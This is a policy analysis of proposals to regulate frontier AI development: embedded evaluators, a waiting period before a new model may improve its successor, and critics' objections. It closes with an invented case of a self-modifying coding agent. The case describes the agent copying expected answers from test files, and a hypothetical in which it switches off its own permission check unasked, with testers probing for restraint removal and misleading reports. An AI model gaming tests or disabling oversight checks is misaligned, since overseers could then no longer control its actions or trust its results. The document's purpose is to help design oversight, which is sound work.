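On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving developers more of that burden. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

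Mynavi News (2026), a Japanese news site, describes the principles in more detail. Developers would assess risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally, and before release. These assessments would include the internal models that most current laws cover late or not at all. A government body or a licensed third party would test the models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release under clear procedures. They could also block models that reached a given level of capability without the safety and security to match. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could go further in most areas.

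An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes the reason Amodei gave in September for using them, which is that Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An embedded evaluator can ask about what the reports leave out. According to Rediff, an Indian news site, Anthropic's Michael Sellitto compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and said the company was working with METR and the consulting firm Accenture.

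Bank supervisors answer to a public authority, though, whereas Anthropic chose its evaluators. Tech Trenches reports that METR spent 11 weeks inside the company, and that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that developers haven't given evaluators the full access an employee has, because protecting intellectual property makes that expensive and inconvenient. A law could let developers keep trade secrets out of the public report while requiring evaluators to give the regulator the full version.

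Under the speed limit, a developer that trained a markedly more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and the agency in charge could extend the wait. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give researchers time to study the new model before it influenced its successor.

Anthropic's own version lasts 14 days. During that time, each model that advances the frontier may be used for safety and security work, but not for research meant to make future models more capable. Parekh notes that Amodei calls such steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Amodei says in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, that Anthropic may lengthen the period and that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.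 The company has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the 14-day wait, and that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. That distinction will often be unclear, because a tool that finds out why a model fails at long tasks could help researchers make it both safer and more capable. Sellitto agrees that a legal waiting period would need some means of verification. The developer could log every research job that calls the new model, with its stated purpose, and an embedded evaluator could examine a random sample. The logging system would have to be outside the control of the teams whose work it records.

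### Recognising a markedly stronger model

To enforce the wait, a regulator must decide which models count as markedly stronger. If the test were a rise of ten points on a research benchmark, a developer could train three models in succession, each six points better than the last, and never have to wait. The regulator should therefore compare each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period. Both models should be given the same tasks, tools and token budget, and the regulator should replace the tasks when the best models solve nearly all of them.

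Another possible measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Parekh reports that Amodei credits OpenAI with a new yardstick for capability based on it. The usual definition, for a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$, is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among eight options. Perplexity is easy to compute and doesn't depend on anyone writing fair tasks. But it must be adjusted to compare models that divide text into different tokens, and it misses much of what matters for research. Training a model to use tools and recover from errors can make it far better at research without improving its prediction of ordinary text.

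Both measures also take time, while a developer could start using the model on the day training ends. The law could require developers to wait before using any new frontier model, but let them end the wait early by showing that the model is no stronger than its predecessor. This would give them a reason to test promptly. The law would also need to define when training ends, because a developer could use a partly trained version for research while still training the final one.

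Even a good measure of models would miss improvements in the scaffold, like those the Darwin Gödel Machine makes. A developer could use such improvements to speed up its research without training a new model, and the waiting period would never begin.

### Critics of the plan

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the waiting period in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. For example, if the older model allowed research at 90% of the new one's speed, a 60-day wait would set research back by only six days. In his first essay, Amodei argued for gaining an extra year or two, and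 Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't achieve that.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

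These calculations give good reason to doubt that a waiting period would slow AI progress much, although Gould and Bostock's figures come from a single forecasting model. They are less relevant to the waiting period's other purpose, giving people time to examine the new model. The EU code's 20 business days for an evaluation would fit into 60 days but not into 14, so a regulator that mainly wants time for testing has a reason to prefer the longer period.

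Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, reports further objections. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety organisation, says nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that reviewing models case by case will fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They fear companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Representative Casar wants a ban instead.

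Westover and Sheffield's objection applies to any scheme of capability review. An approval is harder to misuse as a general certificate of safety if it states what the testers tried and how long it remains valid. But such an approval doesn't help if the tests miss a catastrophic ability, and a regulator that expects the tests to miss one has a reason to prefer general limits on development.

Others worry about who would control the regulator. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest laboratories, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and shut out competitors. Tech Trenches similarly argues that a laboratory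 trying to reach the frontier would have to pay for the same tests and evaluators with far less money.

The plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would exempt most start-ups but not those close to catching up. Public funding for those start-ups' tests would reduce their disadvantage. Publishing the reasons for decisions, allowing appeals to a court and banning officials from moving straight into jobs at the companies they supervise would address part of Le Pogam's other complaint.

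Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will support its ideas in practice. He points out that the only federal bill the company has promoted, the October draft, contained almost none of them. Mowshowitz raises a related problem with risk reports. Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping another as its own policy, so a regulator may receive a document that satisfies the law but doesn't guide the company's decisions. An embedded evaluator could check which framework the staff follow.

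### An invented case

This case and its numbers are invented. A firm with 30 employees sells a coding agent built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The firm didn't train the model, which is below every compute threshold. The agent keeps notes between sessions and can edit its own scaffold. It runs on the firm's servers and can change test copies of customers' software, but it can't release anything. In three weeks, its score on 200 held-out programming tasks rises from 30% to 42%.

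A compute trigger would never select this agent. The regulator learns of the agent only because it also requires firms to report any agent that can write to its own scaffold. No law described here imposes that duty. The firm isn't a model provider under the AI Act, its agent isn't high-risk, and neither SB 53 nor the Great American draft covers the firm. The case therefore assumes a regulator that can use all five responses in the table and the draft definitions proposed earlier.

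The firm stated in its notification that an engineer can refuse any patch. The change log lists 63 patches in three weeks, 57 of which went live overnight before anyone had opened them. Under the draft definition of self-modification, those 57 count as the agent's own changes. The official still needs to know whether those changes improved the agent.

The firm used the same 200 tasks both times, so testers can compare the results task by task. The agent solved $b = 34$ tasks that it had failed before and failed $c = 10$ that it had solved before. With $n = 200$, the 95% interval for the gain is approximately

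$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

or 12 points plus or minus 6.3. Chance is an unlikely explanation. The testers then read the 34 new successes and find that in three of them the agent had copied the expected answer from a test file. Counting those as failures reduces the gain to 10.5 points, with an interval of roughly 4 to 17.

The tasks may also no longer be held out, because the agent has attempted them once and its notes could contain solutions. The testers therefore write 200 new tasks and run four versions of the agent on them, all with the same model and token budget. They use saved copies because the live agent would keep changing during the review.

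| | Empty memory | Three weeks of notes |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 29% | 31% |
| Edited scaffold | 38% | 40% |

The original version scores almost the same on the new and old tasks, which suggests the two sets are similarly difficult. The edited scaffold adds nine points whichever memory the agent uses. The notes add two points, which is too small a gain to distinguish from chance with 200 tasks. The agent has improved itself, mainly by rewriting its code, and it meets the definition of self-modification.

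The system doesn't meet the definition of long-range planning. After spending the permitted ten engineer-days on better tools and prompts, the testers give it 20 tasks that each take skilled people 40 hours, and it completes one. The upper end of the 95% interval for its success rate is about 25%, well below the 50% threshold.

The testers next check whether the agent tends to remove restraints. They add a permission check that slows every command and ask the agent to make itself faster. In 60 runs it never removes the check, so the true removal rate is probably no higher than 5%. Its written reasoning also shows no sign that it recognised the test, though this is only weak evidence that it didn't.

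The trial of misleading reports is inconclusive. Reviewers approve 6 of 50 faulty pieces of work when they see only the logs, and 7 of 50 when they also see the agent's report. The difference is two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −11 to 15. The testers would need about 350 faulty pieces in each group to narrow that interval to five points either side of the estimate.

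The firm's records show, as the tests couldn't, that none of the 63 patches changed the permission rules or the logging. But both are stored in a folder that the agent can edit. The records also show that the agent has no credentials for renting servers. This matters more than usual because an agent on an open-weight model doesn't have to steal its weights to copy itself and needs only a machine and its scaffold.

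The official decides to allow the agent with conditions. The firm must move the permission rules and logs to a place where the agent can't write. New patches may go live only once a week, after the firm has tested them against the original version. Anyone approving the agent's work must see the logs as well as its report. This addresses the uncertainty left by the inconclusive trial and takes less work than hundreds of further reviews. The approval expires after six months, or sooner if the score reaches 50% or the agent gains a new permission.

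With the costs and harms from the earlier calculation, conditions are worthwhile if the official thinks there is more than a 3.3% chance that the agent will eventually weaken its restraints. Sixty clean runs can't rule out a chance that high for an agent that makes three patches a day. But none of the evidence brings the probability near the 80% needed for a hold.

### The fact that would reverse the decision

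A larger improvement alone wouldn't change the decision. If the score had risen by 25 points, the official would want an earlier retest but would have no more evidence of harm. If the model were above the EU's compute threshold, the Commission would have powers over its provider, but the firm's agent would behave as it does now.

The decision would change if the log showed that one of the patches had switched off the permission check. Suppose the agent did this on the twelfth day without being asked, and the check stayed off for nine days before anybody noticed. The rest of the case, including the score and the 60 clean runs, stays the same.

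The official would no longer have to estimate whether the agent might weaken a restraint, because it already has. The 60 clean runs would count for much less, since they evidently failed to reproduce what happened in ordinary use. Conditions would also look less reliable at a firm that took nine days to notice. If conditions would prevent only 30% of the harm instead of 60%, a hold would prevent a further €6.5 million of harm for the same extra cost of €2.8 million, so it would be worthwhile at any probability above 43%.

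The official therefore orders a hold on the edited agent. The firm may offer customers the original version, with its scaffold locked, so they lose only the improvement. To have the hold lifted, the firm must account for what the agent did during the nine days, show that the agent can no longer reach the check, and pass new tests based on the circumstances in which the agent removed the check.

This hold is enforceable because the agent runs on the firm's servers. If customers had downloaded it, the firm could stop selling the edited version and warn them, but each customer would have to decide whether to switch off its own copy.
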